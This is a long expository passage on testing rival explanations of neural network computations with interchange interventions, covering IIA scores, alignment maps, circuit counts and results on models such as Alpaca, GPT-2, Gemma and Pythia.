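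The researchers chose a source input for which the rival algorithms would give different answers after a swap. The source lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers replaced the activations at the last token of the base input with those from the source.

| If the swapped activations carry | Answer to the base question |
|---|---|
| the position (second) | jam |
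| the name (Ann) | ale |
| a pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| nothing that the later layers use | tea |

With 20 pairs or triples in the list, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model relied almost exclusively on position when the position taken from the source was near the start or end of the list. In the middle, position predicted only about 20% of the answers, and the other two mechanisms accounted for many of the rest.

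This design left two explanations open for "pie", since the activations might carry either a pointer or the answer itself. To separate these, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used sources whose answer, such as "cod", appears nowhere in the base. The model should then answer "cod" if the activations carry the answer, but not if they carry a pointer, because the base has no "cod" to point to. With swaps at the layer they had been studying, the model did not answer "cod", but with swaps one layer later it did. The later result rules out the explanation that the model just avoids words missing from the prompt.

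They then fitted a causal model that mixes all three mechanisms, with weights that depend on position. On a scale where 1 means the causal model and the language model give identical probabilities for the possible answers, it scored 0.95 on average. A model using only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all answers as equally likely. The swaps are strong evidence against position as the whole explanation. They provide less evidence about where the three signals are located, because each swap replaced the entire vector of activations at the last token.

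Candidate algorithms can also predict different outputs when the base and source come from different tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that a swap from "six months after August" into a plain addition problem often makes Llama-3.1-8B answer 14 (8 + 6). That answer would be unexpected if the model had computed the month directly by modular addition.

### What a partial score can hide

Li and colleagues applied their graph method to the same kind of lookup, with ten groups per list and position as the only candidate. Only 24% of prompt pairs gave the predicted answer in both directions. The hypothesis worked mostly on prompts that asked about the first three groups or the last one, the same pattern that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by inspecting each position.

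A classifier that used only the position of the queried group found a region with an IIA of 90%. A second classifier found a region with an IIA of 98% using features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Both figures are for prompts that weren't used to form the groups, so the method did more than select swaps that happened to succeed. The positional algorithm therefore describes the model well on some inputs and poorly on others, which a single average would have hidden.

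However, a high score within a region can be misleading. Li and colleagues also tested whether Llama-3.1-8B stores the language spoken in a city separately from facts such as its country and time zone. The task comes from the benchmark *RAVEL* (2024), which also introduced a version of DAS that trains a subspace so that swapping it changes one fact about a city but not the others. The IIA for language on held-out cities was only 14.3%, but the graph contained two dense groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%.

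Li and colleagues interpret this as a subspace that separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. The 98% doesn't support even this limited claim, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace with no influence on the output would pass every such test. The groups in the positional task are more convincing because they include several positions, so many swaps within them should change the answer.

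### Four candidates for Alpaca

The best-known early comparison of rivals in a large language model is in *Interpretability at Scale*. The researchers gave Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, a price range and an amount, and told it to say "yes" only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They wrote down four algorithms that would always be right:

- check whether the amount is above the lower limit, and leave the rest to the final step;
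- check the amount against each limit separately, then combine the two results;
- compute the midpoint of the range, then compare the amount's distance from it with half the width of the range;
- store the range as a single unit and compare the amount with it at the end.

The table shows the best IIA that Boundless DAS found for each algorithm across the layers and tokens tested, next to the approximate score for a random rotation.

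| Candidate algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both limits | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Range as a unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The baselines differ because the algorithms differ in how often a swap should change the answer. The top two candidates each beat their own baseline by at least 36 points, and the others beat theirs by 10 to 12. Gains of 10 to 12 points are unimpressive. The same search reached an IIA of up to 0.69 at some tokens in an untrained network of the same design, which couldn't do the task at all. Always giving the most common answer would score 0.66.

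When the researchers changed the prompts, the alignments in the untrained network failed completely, but Alpaca's still worked. An alignment for the lower limit, trained on prompts with one price range, scored 0.95 on another range. An alignment for both limits scored 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". These results are better evidence than the original scores, since an alignment that only relies on quirks of the training prompts should not work so well on different ones.

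The comparison gives grounds for preferring the algorithms that check the limits to the two others. It doesn't settle the choice between the top two, which are compatible because one is part of the other, and it doesn't rule out an algorithm that nobody wrote down. *Interpretability at Scale* notes that even an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, but perhaps not the only one. It also cautions that a low score doesn't prove a structure is missing, since Boundless DAS might overlook a variable that the network stores in a highly non-linear way. The midpoint is more likely to be missed this way than a yes-or-no check, because it can take many values.

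### Combining candidates

A candidate algorithm that scores 70% might be mostly right, or it might be wrong with a few lucky matches. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, suggest a third possibility, that the network uses different procedures for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested candidates for each stage of the sum. Up to layer 4, each number had its own site. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, no informative candidate was fully accurate, but the one that added the first two numbers first did better than those that started with another pair.

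The candidate whose only intermediate variable is the total had a perfect score in every layer. This is because swapping everything that determines the answer always produces the source's answer, however the network computes it. Pîslar and colleagues call this candidate the trivial model. IIA therefore can't be the only thing to maximise, since the least informative hypothesis always scores highest.

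They therefore also measure a hypothesis's strength, meaning the share of inputs it assigns to a candidate other than the trivial one. Their program uses a graph of successful swaps to assign inputs to candidates, and the rest go to the trivial candidate. On a second task, with 64 short logical expressions, the individual candidates each covered at most half the inputs at an IIA of 100%. One combination covered 75%, and another 88%.

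Some of this gain comes from how the program builds the combinations. It assigns inputs to candidates according to which swaps succeeded, and scores only swaps between inputs assigned to the same candidate. A second candidate can therefore add coverage even if the network doesn't switch between procedures. The evidence for switching is stronger if one can predict from a new input which procedure the network will use, and Li and colleagues test this with classifiers.

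*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* applies a similar mixture to a task that models often get wrong. The model reads about, for example, a technician called "they" and a customer called "she", and must then choose a pronoun for the technician. It might retrieve the pronoun given for the technician, repeat the most recent one, or use a stereotype about the job. Boundless DAS found a site with a substantial IIA for each of these mechanisms in all six models searched. In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the scores were 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90, so the swaps ruled out none of the three mechanisms.

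A mixture of all three mechanisms matched the models' pronoun probabilities closely, with similarities of 0.915 to 0.995 across ten models. But in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, removing the mechanism that retrieves the technician's pronoun left the similarity unchanged at 0.961, even though that mechanism had an IIA of 0.94. Swapping a site can evidently control the output even if the mechanism adds little to an account of what the model does.

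### A carry that swaps could not find

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry of pencil-and-paper addition in two versions of the 7-billion-parameter language model Olmo 3. The earlier version had learned from worked examples, and the later one had gone through further training, including reinforcement learning. Dalton paired four-digit problems so that swapping the carry into one column should change exactly one digit of the answer. On 64 held-out pairs, swaps using Boundless DAS produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the earlier version and eight (12.5%) in the later one.

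These scores aren't comparable with those from the logic puzzle, where a site with no effect could score 81%. Here every swap should change the answer, so a site with no effect would score 0%. Eight successes out of 64 is above that, but far too few to support the claim that the subspace holds the carry. Replacing all the activations at eight neighbouring tokens did no better, and never produced the full predicted answer on another 64 pairs.

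The low score doesn't show that the model adds without carrying. Dalton tried DAS in only four of the model's 32 layers, at two locations in each. The alignment map was a rotation, so it could have missed a carry stored non-linearly. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has nearly 17 million entries, and Dalton had 1,024 pairs to train it on, so gradient descent may have failed to find a good one. The carry might also be spread over several tokens, so that a swap at one of them leaves the original value available at the others. Dalton acknowledges most of these possibilities, and adds that the carry may be the wrong variable to look for. The low score is evidence only against the combination of this algorithm with these sites, this kind of map and this amount of training.

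A simple linear decoder gave some reason to expect a carry. It predicted whether a column received a carry from the activations at the end of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the activations along the decoder's direction had no more effect on the answer than pushing them in random directions.

After rotations also failed to find a carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried a more flexible alignment map in *Parasite Features*. They let the map stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, and swaps of the carry then worked much more reliably. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map had found, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. This suggests that the search had found a way to control the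 answer rather than the carry the model normally uses. It doesn't prove that the two dimensions play no role in addition, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

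## Counting the algorithms that pass

Researchers wrote down only two algorithms for the logic puzzle and four for Alpaca. Counting all the algorithms that would pass requires trying every one, which is feasible only for a very small network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with a few neurons per layer on logic gates, mainly XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Such a network has only four possible inputs, so a computer can list every part of the network that might matter, every logic formula up to a chosen depth and every way of matching the formulas to those parts, then check each match on all four inputs.

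### Two ways to search

To explain a network, researchers usually either find the relevant part and then work out what it computes, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested both approaches.

The circuit-first search begins by listing circuits, which are parts of the network that still reproduce the behaviour under study when the rest is removed or neutralised. The circuit error measures how badly a circuit reproduces that behaviour, and is zero for a perfect circuit. The next step is to interpret the circuit by giving each neuron a logic gate and a cut-off that turns its activation into true or false. This is a consistent mapping if, on every input, each neuron's value matches its gate's output for the values of the neurons feeding it. Checking this takes recordings from the four ordinary inputs, but no swaps.

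The algorithm-first search does use swaps. It takes a formula for XOR, tries different sites for its intermediate variables, and keeps the placements with an IIA of 100%. Méloux and colleagues counted only minimal placements, which contain no unnecessary neurons.

In one XOR network, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Both formulas tested in the algorithm-first search achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), at a combined 159 minimal placements.

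Méloux and colleagues enumerated 56 formulas for XOR, so we can't infer from two successes in two attempts how many of the 56 would pass. In the paper's appendix, which uses another XOR network, four of the 56 passed, at 12 placements. The swaps therefore rejected 52 formulas that give the right output on every input, none of which could be rejected by looking at outputs alone.

The counts rise steeply as the layers get wider:

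| Neurons per hidden layer | Median placements with perfect IIA | Median circuit interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 38 |
| 5 | 3,700 | 910,000 |

Some growth is unavoidable, because a layer of two neurons contains only three possible groups of neurons, while a layer of five contains 31. Still, fewer than 2% of the networks had just one minimal placement. Longer training and added noise did not remove the problem. Teaching one network several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because fewer neurons were available for each gate.

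Méloux and colleagues also searched part of a larger network trained on MNIST handwritten digits and found 3,209 circuits. They counted only the places where the computation might happen, without counting the algorithms that fit each circuit.

### Different algorithms, or one algorithm in several places

The 159 placements belong to only two algorithms, so nearly all of that number reflects uncertainty about location. There are at most two candidates for which algorithm the network uses.

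The circuit-first count also shrinks if we group interpretations that give each neuron the same values. The appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit, which form six groups of four. In some interpretations, a certain neuron computes X OR Y, where X is NOT (A AND B) and Y is NOT (A OR B). In others, the same neuron copies X. But X is true whenever Y is, so X OR Y equals X on all four inputs. The members of a group differ only in what a gate would do with combinations that no input produces. A swap could produce such a combination, for example by taking X from (1, 1) and Y from (0, 0), but the circuit-first search doesn't make swaps.

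The six groups come from different choices of cut-off. One neuron in the first hidden layer counts as NOT (A AND B) with a cut-off of −0.003 and as NOT (A OR B) with a cut-off of 0.321, so its activation is lowest when both inputs are true, higher when one is, and highest when neither is. It seems more natural to say that the neuron tracks how many inputs are true. The search couldn't find that explanation because it treated every neuron as either true or false. Some of the apparently rival algorithms may be different ways of splitting one graded quantity into two values.

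The four formulas that passed the swap test in this network have a similar problem:

| Label | Formula | Minimal placements |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) | 2 |
| F2 | NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)) | 2 |
| F3 | NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)) AND (A OR B) | 4 |
| F4 | NOT (((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)) OR NOT (A OR B)) | 4 |

F1 and F2 use the same neurons. F1 has a variable for A OR B where F2 has one for NOT (A OR B), and they differ in the same way over A AND B. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" turns the internal states of one into those of the other, so they are strongly equivalent by Buller's standard. F3 and F4 are strongly equivalent to each other for the same reason. That leaves two distinct algorithms, of which F3 is odd because it computes the full answer and then needlessly combines it with A OR B again.

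F1 and F3 are different algorithms, since they can predict different outputs for the same swap. One listed placement of F1 stores A OR B in the first neuron of the first hidden layer, and one of F3 stores NOT (A OR B) there. If that neuron is swapped with (0, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, F1 predicts an output of 1 and F3 predicts 0. The network can return only one of these, so at least one of the two placements should have failed under the paper's definition of IIA. Either the published list contains an error or the search used a looser test than the definition. In either case, this network is poor evidence that incompatible algorithms can both pass.

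More generally, two algorithms that predict different outputs for the same swap at the same site can't both have perfect IIA. Rival algorithms can both pass if they use different sites, or if their predictions differ only for untested swaps.

### How demanding the test was

With four inputs, there are only 16 base-source pairs for each variable. For A OR B in F1, the output should change in five of them. A site gets a perfect score if intervening on it produces those five changes and leaves the output unchanged in the other 11 pairs. A task with more inputs would give a wrong algorithm many more chances to fail.

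The paper's definition of IIA also covers swapping only one variable at a time. Swapping several together would eliminate some rivals. Suppose the variables of one XOR algorithm occupy some of the neurons in a layer, and the variables of another occupy all the rest. Suppose we also set the first group of neurons to its activations from the input (0, 1), and the second group to its activations from (0, 0). This is the same as swapping all the first algorithm's variables into the base (0, 0), so that algorithm predicts 1. It is also the same as swapping all the second algorithm's variables into the base (0, 1), so that one predicts 0. The network's output must contradict one of them. If each algorithm has two variables, single swaps never create this state, and both algorithms might pass.

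This argument doesn't apply if the two algorithms share neurons, or if neither uses some neuron that affects the output. So joint swaps wouldn't necessarily leave a single algorithm, and it is unclear how many of the 159 placements would survive them. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest stricter criteria based on causal abstraction, or several criteria at once, as a possible way forward. (They add that predicting or controlling a network may not require a unique explanation, though they think understanding it does.)

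Redundant neurons also increase the count. In the appendix network, either of two neurons can serve as the site for A OR B, which doubles the placements of F1 without adding an algorithm. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up with small networks trained on logic tasks, found that wider hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Simpler tasks led to a single causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits. A high circuit count is therefore compatible with a single procedure, especially for a task as easy as XOR.

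### Sparsity as a tie-breaker

Preferring the sparsest explanation, meaning the one with the fewest neurons or connections, may not settle the choice. In the results of Méloux and colleagues, the 159 placements were already minimal, so discarding unnecessary neurons had not made the explanation unique. The circuit with 24 interpretations was also among the 12 sparsest of the 59 perfect circuits in its network, so choosing a sparse circuit can still leave open what it computes.

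It is unclear what "smallest" should mean. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of a minimal circuit, using a toy network that combines five components with XOR. One component alone gives the right output, and the other four form two pairs whose members cancel each other out. If we keep the essential component and one pair, removing either member of the pair makes the output wrong because nothing cancels the other, but we can remove both together. A search that deletes one component at a time would therefore stop at these three components, while a search over all combinations would find the circuit with one.

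Training networks to be sparse doesn't help much either. In the follow-up study on logic tasks, methods that encourage sparsity, such as penalising large weights, correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit.

Sparsity is still useful for removing parts that do nothing. But using it to choose between the remaining explanations has the same weakness as counting operations in A and B, because training doesn't necessarily produce the procedure with the fewest parts or operations.

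### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every algorithm for a language model, so the larger studies count circuits instead. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". A circuit here is a set of edges, the connections that pass information between the model's components. The researchers searched for small sets of edges that do the task when every other edge carries zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges.

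This produced two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289, out of roughly 32,500 in the model. Both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Across 20 searches with the penalty, average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible circuits. If the output is roughly a sum of contributions from many edges, very different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same total. Small differences in that total don't matter as long as the right name still scores highest.

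They conclude that a task can have several distinct mechanisms in one model, all active during normal operation. However, the two circuits seem less independent than you would expect from their small overlap. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still there. Either the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit when it isn't isolated. Either way, the second circuit is not a separate route that can take over when the first is removed.

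The smallest circuit Chen and colleagues found raises a similar doubt. Its three edges run from the input through an early layer and one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to the output, and it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of these edges from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues removed all three edges from their existing circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded the three edges from the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They found good circuits without these edges only after splitting the task by the order in which the two names first appear. The three edges therefore look nearly essential as a group for the task as a whole.

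The number of circuits also depends on what they must reproduce. With another search method, edge pruning, circuits that only had to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 6.4%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the stricter target retains edges unrelated to the task. They may be right, but choosing between two names is a very easy test, and a search over 32,500 edges may well produce a circuit that passes it in a way the intact model doesn't use.

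On the same task, He et al. found far fewer possible locations when they used swaps and left the rest of the network running normally. They examined GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed only in random seed. In each model, they selected the 14 most influential attention heads and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Each swap replaced the heads' outputs at the last token and succeeded if the model then preferred the correct name for the source prompt.

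In each of the five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs among the 144 heads succeeded more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small had no such pair and needed three heads. So a variable can have a unique smallest site, at least when the sites are whole attention heads and the researcher fixes the threshold in advance. With a threshold of 95%, some of the five models also needed three heads. The test identifies where the models carry the answer at the end of the prompt but not how they computed it, because swapping the finished answer would succeed under any correct algorithm.

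In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to find out whether different circuits mean different computations. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task in which a prompt of random words with the pattern "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". There were five conditions, with words drawn from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture. Three searches for each model and condition produced 75 circuits.

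In the largest model, circuits from different conditions overlapped by 37% on average. But two circuits from the same condition overlapped by only 39%, so most of the variation came from the search rather than from the words. Edges that appeared in only one condition rarely reappeared when the researchers repeated the search. Adding these edges to those common to all conditions improved performance on other words almost as much as on the words they came from. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most conditions shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swaps between prompts with rare and common words also indicated that the internal representations were interchangeable.

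Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits implement the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests found separate circuits with different functions in the six trained models where removing components confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network.

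This is good evidence that different-looking circuits needn't be rival algorithms. It supports Méloux and colleagues' finding that many circuits can fit one behaviour, extends it to language models, and suggests that the circuits differ mostly in location. It doesn't rule out rival algorithms for the shared edges, because Makou and colleagues did not test competing accounts of the copying against each other. Their circuits also treat all token positions alike, so they could have missed a difference in how the model handles particular positions.

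## How the choice of alignment map decides the result

In the counting studies, researchers looked for an algorithm's variables in whole neurons, attention heads or edges. With DAS, a researcher can look for them in any coordinates that the alignment map creates. Geiger and colleagues noted when they introduced the method that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a particular alignment. The result for a candidate algorithm therefore depends on which alignment maps the researcher allows.

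### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm passes

DAS normally uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if we accept every invertible map. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, at least for the kind of intervention that researchers actually make, in which every swapped value comes from a real input. The theorem covers joint swaps of several variables as well as single ones. It rests on five assumptions:

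1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts, and for digital images of a given size, in which each pixel has finitely many possible values.
2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network return it without a tie. No real input has to produce that setting.
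4. The network has enough room. It can give each variable of the algorithm a coordinate of its own, in an order of layers that matches the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The third assumption can fail in principle, because the final step of a language model may be unable to make some tokens the most probable, whatever the activations. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rarely a problem in practice.

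The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It gives new coordinates to each of the layer's natural states, which are the activations that inputs produce, so that any single coordinate identifies the whole input. This is possible because different inputs produce different states and there are far more real numbers than inputs. The coordinate assigned to a variable then determines the variable's value, along with everything else about the input.

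A swap takes that coordinate from the source and the others from the base. If the two inputs differ, no input produces this combination, so the map can translate it into any activations it hasn't already used. The proof uses activations that make the later layers return the answer the algorithm predicts. By the third assumption, at least one such setting exists. Slightly different activations give the same answer, so there are infinitely many such settings, enough for every combination to have its own.

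Such a map is a lookup table that contains the correct result of the swap for every pair of base and source inputs, and the network only has to read the result out.

### The proof in miniature

The logic puzzle is small enough to build such a map by hand. Suppose a network's hidden layer copies o1, o2 and o3, and the later layers compute B:

```
output 1 if  max(o1, o3) + max(o2, o3) > 1.5,  otherwise output 0
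```

When the values are 0 or 1, taking the maximum is the same as OR. We want algorithm A to pass with p = o1 AND o2 in a single coordinate. The remaining two coordinates must record whatever else is needed to rebuild the activations. One can hold o3, and the other can hold a label for the setting of o1 and o2, such as a for (0, 0), b for (0, 1) and c for (1, 0). The setting (1, 1) can also use the label c, because p is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (1, 0).

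| o3 | Label | Activations if p = 0 | Activations if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | (0, 0, 0) | none yet |
| 0 | b | (0, 1, 0) | none yet |
| 0 | c | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 1 | a | (0, 0, 1) | none yet |
| 1 | b | (0, 1, 1) | none yet |
| 1 | c | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Swapping p keeps the base's row and takes the column from the source, so the swaps can produce 12 combinations, eight of which are natural states. In the left-hand column, A predicts that the output equals o3, and the natural states there already behave that way. In the right-hand column, A always predicts 1. The two natural states there give 1, and the map has to place the other four combinations on activations that also give 1. It can use the points (1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 3), (1, 1, 4) and (1, 1, 5), which no puzzle produces but for which the formula above returns 1. Since the eight natural states and these four points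 are all different, we can extend the map to the rest of the activation space and keep it invertible. A then passes on all 64 pairs.

A fits this network even without that freedom, because swapping o1 and o2 together also matches A's predictions every time. But the same freedom makes much stranger algorithms fit too. For example, algorithm C first computes e, which is 1 if an odd number of the three facts are true. It then recovers o3 as e XOR o1 XOR o2 and returns (o1 AND o2) OR the recovered o3. This is needlessly roundabout, but it gives the right answer to every puzzle.

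Swapping the unit that holds o3 matches C's predictions on 40 of the 64 pairs, the same number as swapping a site that has no effect on the output. A different map keeps o1 and o2 and replaces the third coordinate with e. After a swap of e, translating back gives the base's o1 and o2 with the value of o3 that C would recover. This is always one of the eight natural states, so a rule against unnatural activations would not exclude C. The network answers each of these states correctly, so C scores 64 out of 64, even though no step of the network computes whether the number of true facts is odd.

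The map in the proof is cruder than both of these. Because each coordinate identifies the whole input, the 64 pairs of base and source give 64 different combinations. Eight of these are natural states, in which base and source are the same input. The map can assign the other 56 arbitrarily.

No map can make A pass the swap test in the earlier network with two hidden units, because the hidden layer has the same activations for (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which violates the second assumption. A candidate can therefore fail because the layer has lost information that the candidate needs, or because the researcher has restricted which maps are allowed. If neither is true, the theorem implies that the candidate will pass.

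### Whether language models lose information

Large language models appear to lose no information about their input. Sutter and colleagues proved that an untrained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, gives different inputs different activations in every layer with probability 1 if its weights start as random real numbers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that training by gradient descent preserves this property. They also proved that the final activations at the last token alone differ between inputs, a stronger result because those activations are a small part of what the model computes for a long prompt.

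Nikolaou and colleagues argue that, for any two prompts, the weights that would give both the same activations form a vanishingly thin set, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Randomly initialized weights have zero probability of falling in that set, and this remains true after any finite number of gradient steps. They also made billions of comparisons between prompts in six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations.

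The proof has exceptions. Rounding the numbers in a network to a few possible values, or giving two tokens exactly the same initial vector, can make two prompts produce the same internal representation. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that attention and normalisation, two standard components of a transformer, are not invertible for arbitrary inputs. Language models are invertible only in the sense that actual texts remain distinguishable, which is all the theorem about alignment maps requires.

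Two hidden states can be distinguishable without the rest of the network being able to use the difference. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that each set of activations has exactly one correct source text, and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues' program reconstructs a prompt exactly by trying tokens at each position until the model produces matching activations. There is no reason to think that a model's later layers do anything similar, but a sufficiently elaborate alignment map can use differences that those layers ignore.

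Lost information will therefore rarely rule out a candidate algorithm for a language model. Whether the candidate passes will depend mostly on how the researcher restricts the alignment map.

### Three kinds of map on small networks

The theorem says that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable number of examples. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the hierarchical equality task, in which the answer is "true" if both pairs of objects match or neither does. They used networks with three layers of 16 neurons and compared three kinds of map:

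- the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best set of them;
- a linear map, in effect the rotation that DAS normally uses;
- a non-linear map, which is itself a neural network of a reversible design.

The reversible network splits the activations into two parts and repeatedly adds a function of one part to the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order undoes these additions, so the map is invertible however complicated the functions are. A deeper or wider network makes the map more flexible.

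The linear map gave results much like those of the original DAS study, in which the two algorithms that use comparisons did much worse in later layers. With a ten-layer non-linear map, both algorithms had nearly perfect IIA in every layer. A researcher using linear maps would conclude that the network has merged the two comparisons by the third layer, but the non-linear map gives no evidence of this.

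The researchers then applied the maps to networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The most flexible map still achieved an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm with both comparisons, where always guessing the same answer would score about 50%. The map had presumably learned to do some of the comparing itself. It hadn't just memorised the training swaps, because these scores came from new examples.

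The algorithm that only stores the first object failed with every kind of map, staying at about 50%, which seems to contradict the theorem. Sutter and colleagues first checked whether the network had lost the object's identity. They ran 1.28 million inputs through it, ten times with different random seeds, and no two gave the same activations. The information was still there, but only in tiny differences between activations. Among inputs with the same two comparison results, the distance between the closest pairs fell from about 0.085 at the input to 0.0003 in the third layer, a factor of roughly 260. Among inputs that differed in at least one comparison result, it fell by a factor of only about 11.

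The map seems to have been too small to exploit such fine differences on a large scale. Its IIA on the training swaps stayed below 0.55 when there were 1.28 million of them, but exceeded 0.99 when there were only 1,000. The lookup table from the proof is evidently learnable when it has few entries. On the full task, the candidate that the original DAS study had rejected still failed under a flexible map of limited size, although it might pass under a larger one.

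### Networks with a known algorithm

None of this shows which kind of map leads to the right conclusion, because nobody knows for certain what the trained networks compute. Sutter and colleagues report a more informative experiment in an appendix, using networks they trained to follow a particular algorithm.

The task has three pairs of objects. Let a, b and c record whether the first, second and third pair match. The answer is (a AND b) OR (b AND c), which is the same as b AND (a OR c). An "expanded" algorithm computes a AND b, computes b AND c, and combines the results with OR. A "factored" algorithm computes a OR c, then combines the result with b using AND. Exchanging AND and OR turns the factored algorithm into algorithm A from the logic puzzle and the expanded one into algorithm B.

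Sutter and colleagues used the method of *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, which adjusts a network's weights until swaps at chosen neurons have the effects a chosen algorithm predicts. They trained some networks to hold the variables of the expanded algorithm in the second layer, and others to hold the variables of the factored algorithm there. Then they froze the weights and tested both algorithms on each network. The table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer. The predicted output differed from the base input's answer in half of the swaps, so a site where swaps had no effect would score 0.50.

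| Algorithm used in training | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded | Expanded | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expanded | Factored | 0.75 | nearly 1.00 |
| Factored | Factored | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Factored | Expanded | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, and non-linear maps could barely tell the two apart. This is good evidence that limiting the map can make the swap test work on rivals as similar as A and B. But this was the most favourable case possible for linear maps, because the training had put each variable in its own set of neurons. Training only on questions and answers doesn't push a network to separate its variables this way.

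For networks trained in that ordinary way, the algorithm that scored higher depended on the map. With linear maps, the factored algorithm did better, particularly in later layers, where the expanded one's score fell towards 0.50. With a one-layer non-linear map, the expanded algorithm was nearly perfect, while the factored one never became perfect in the second layer, however wide the map. With the ten-layer map, both were almost perfect everywhere. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network may first learn a simple encoding of the expanded algorithm's variables and later turn it into a non-linear one. Without independent knowledge of how the network stores its variables, we can't say which of these three results to believe.

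### Untrained language models that pass

The second set of experiments used indirect object identification, the task in which GPT-2 had to choose between Mary and John. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The algorithm uses this variable to return the other person's name.

Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task during training. With a non-linear map, they reached 100% IIA in untrained models of all four sizes. They could also align the algorithm with the two smaller models after training, even though these had not learned the task, but less accurately than before training. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that the activations of small models tend to concentrate in a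 few directions late in training, which makes the information the map needs harder to extract.

Models can pass without solving the task, even though the theorem's fifth assumption is that they solve it. The proof's construction suggests why this assumption matters so little here. When the base and source inputs differ, the alignment map determines the output. The network's own ability matters only when the two inputs are the same, which almost never happens with randomly chosen pairs.

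The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. So the simplest map that works seems to reflect what the model has learned, even when the highest IIA across all maps does not.

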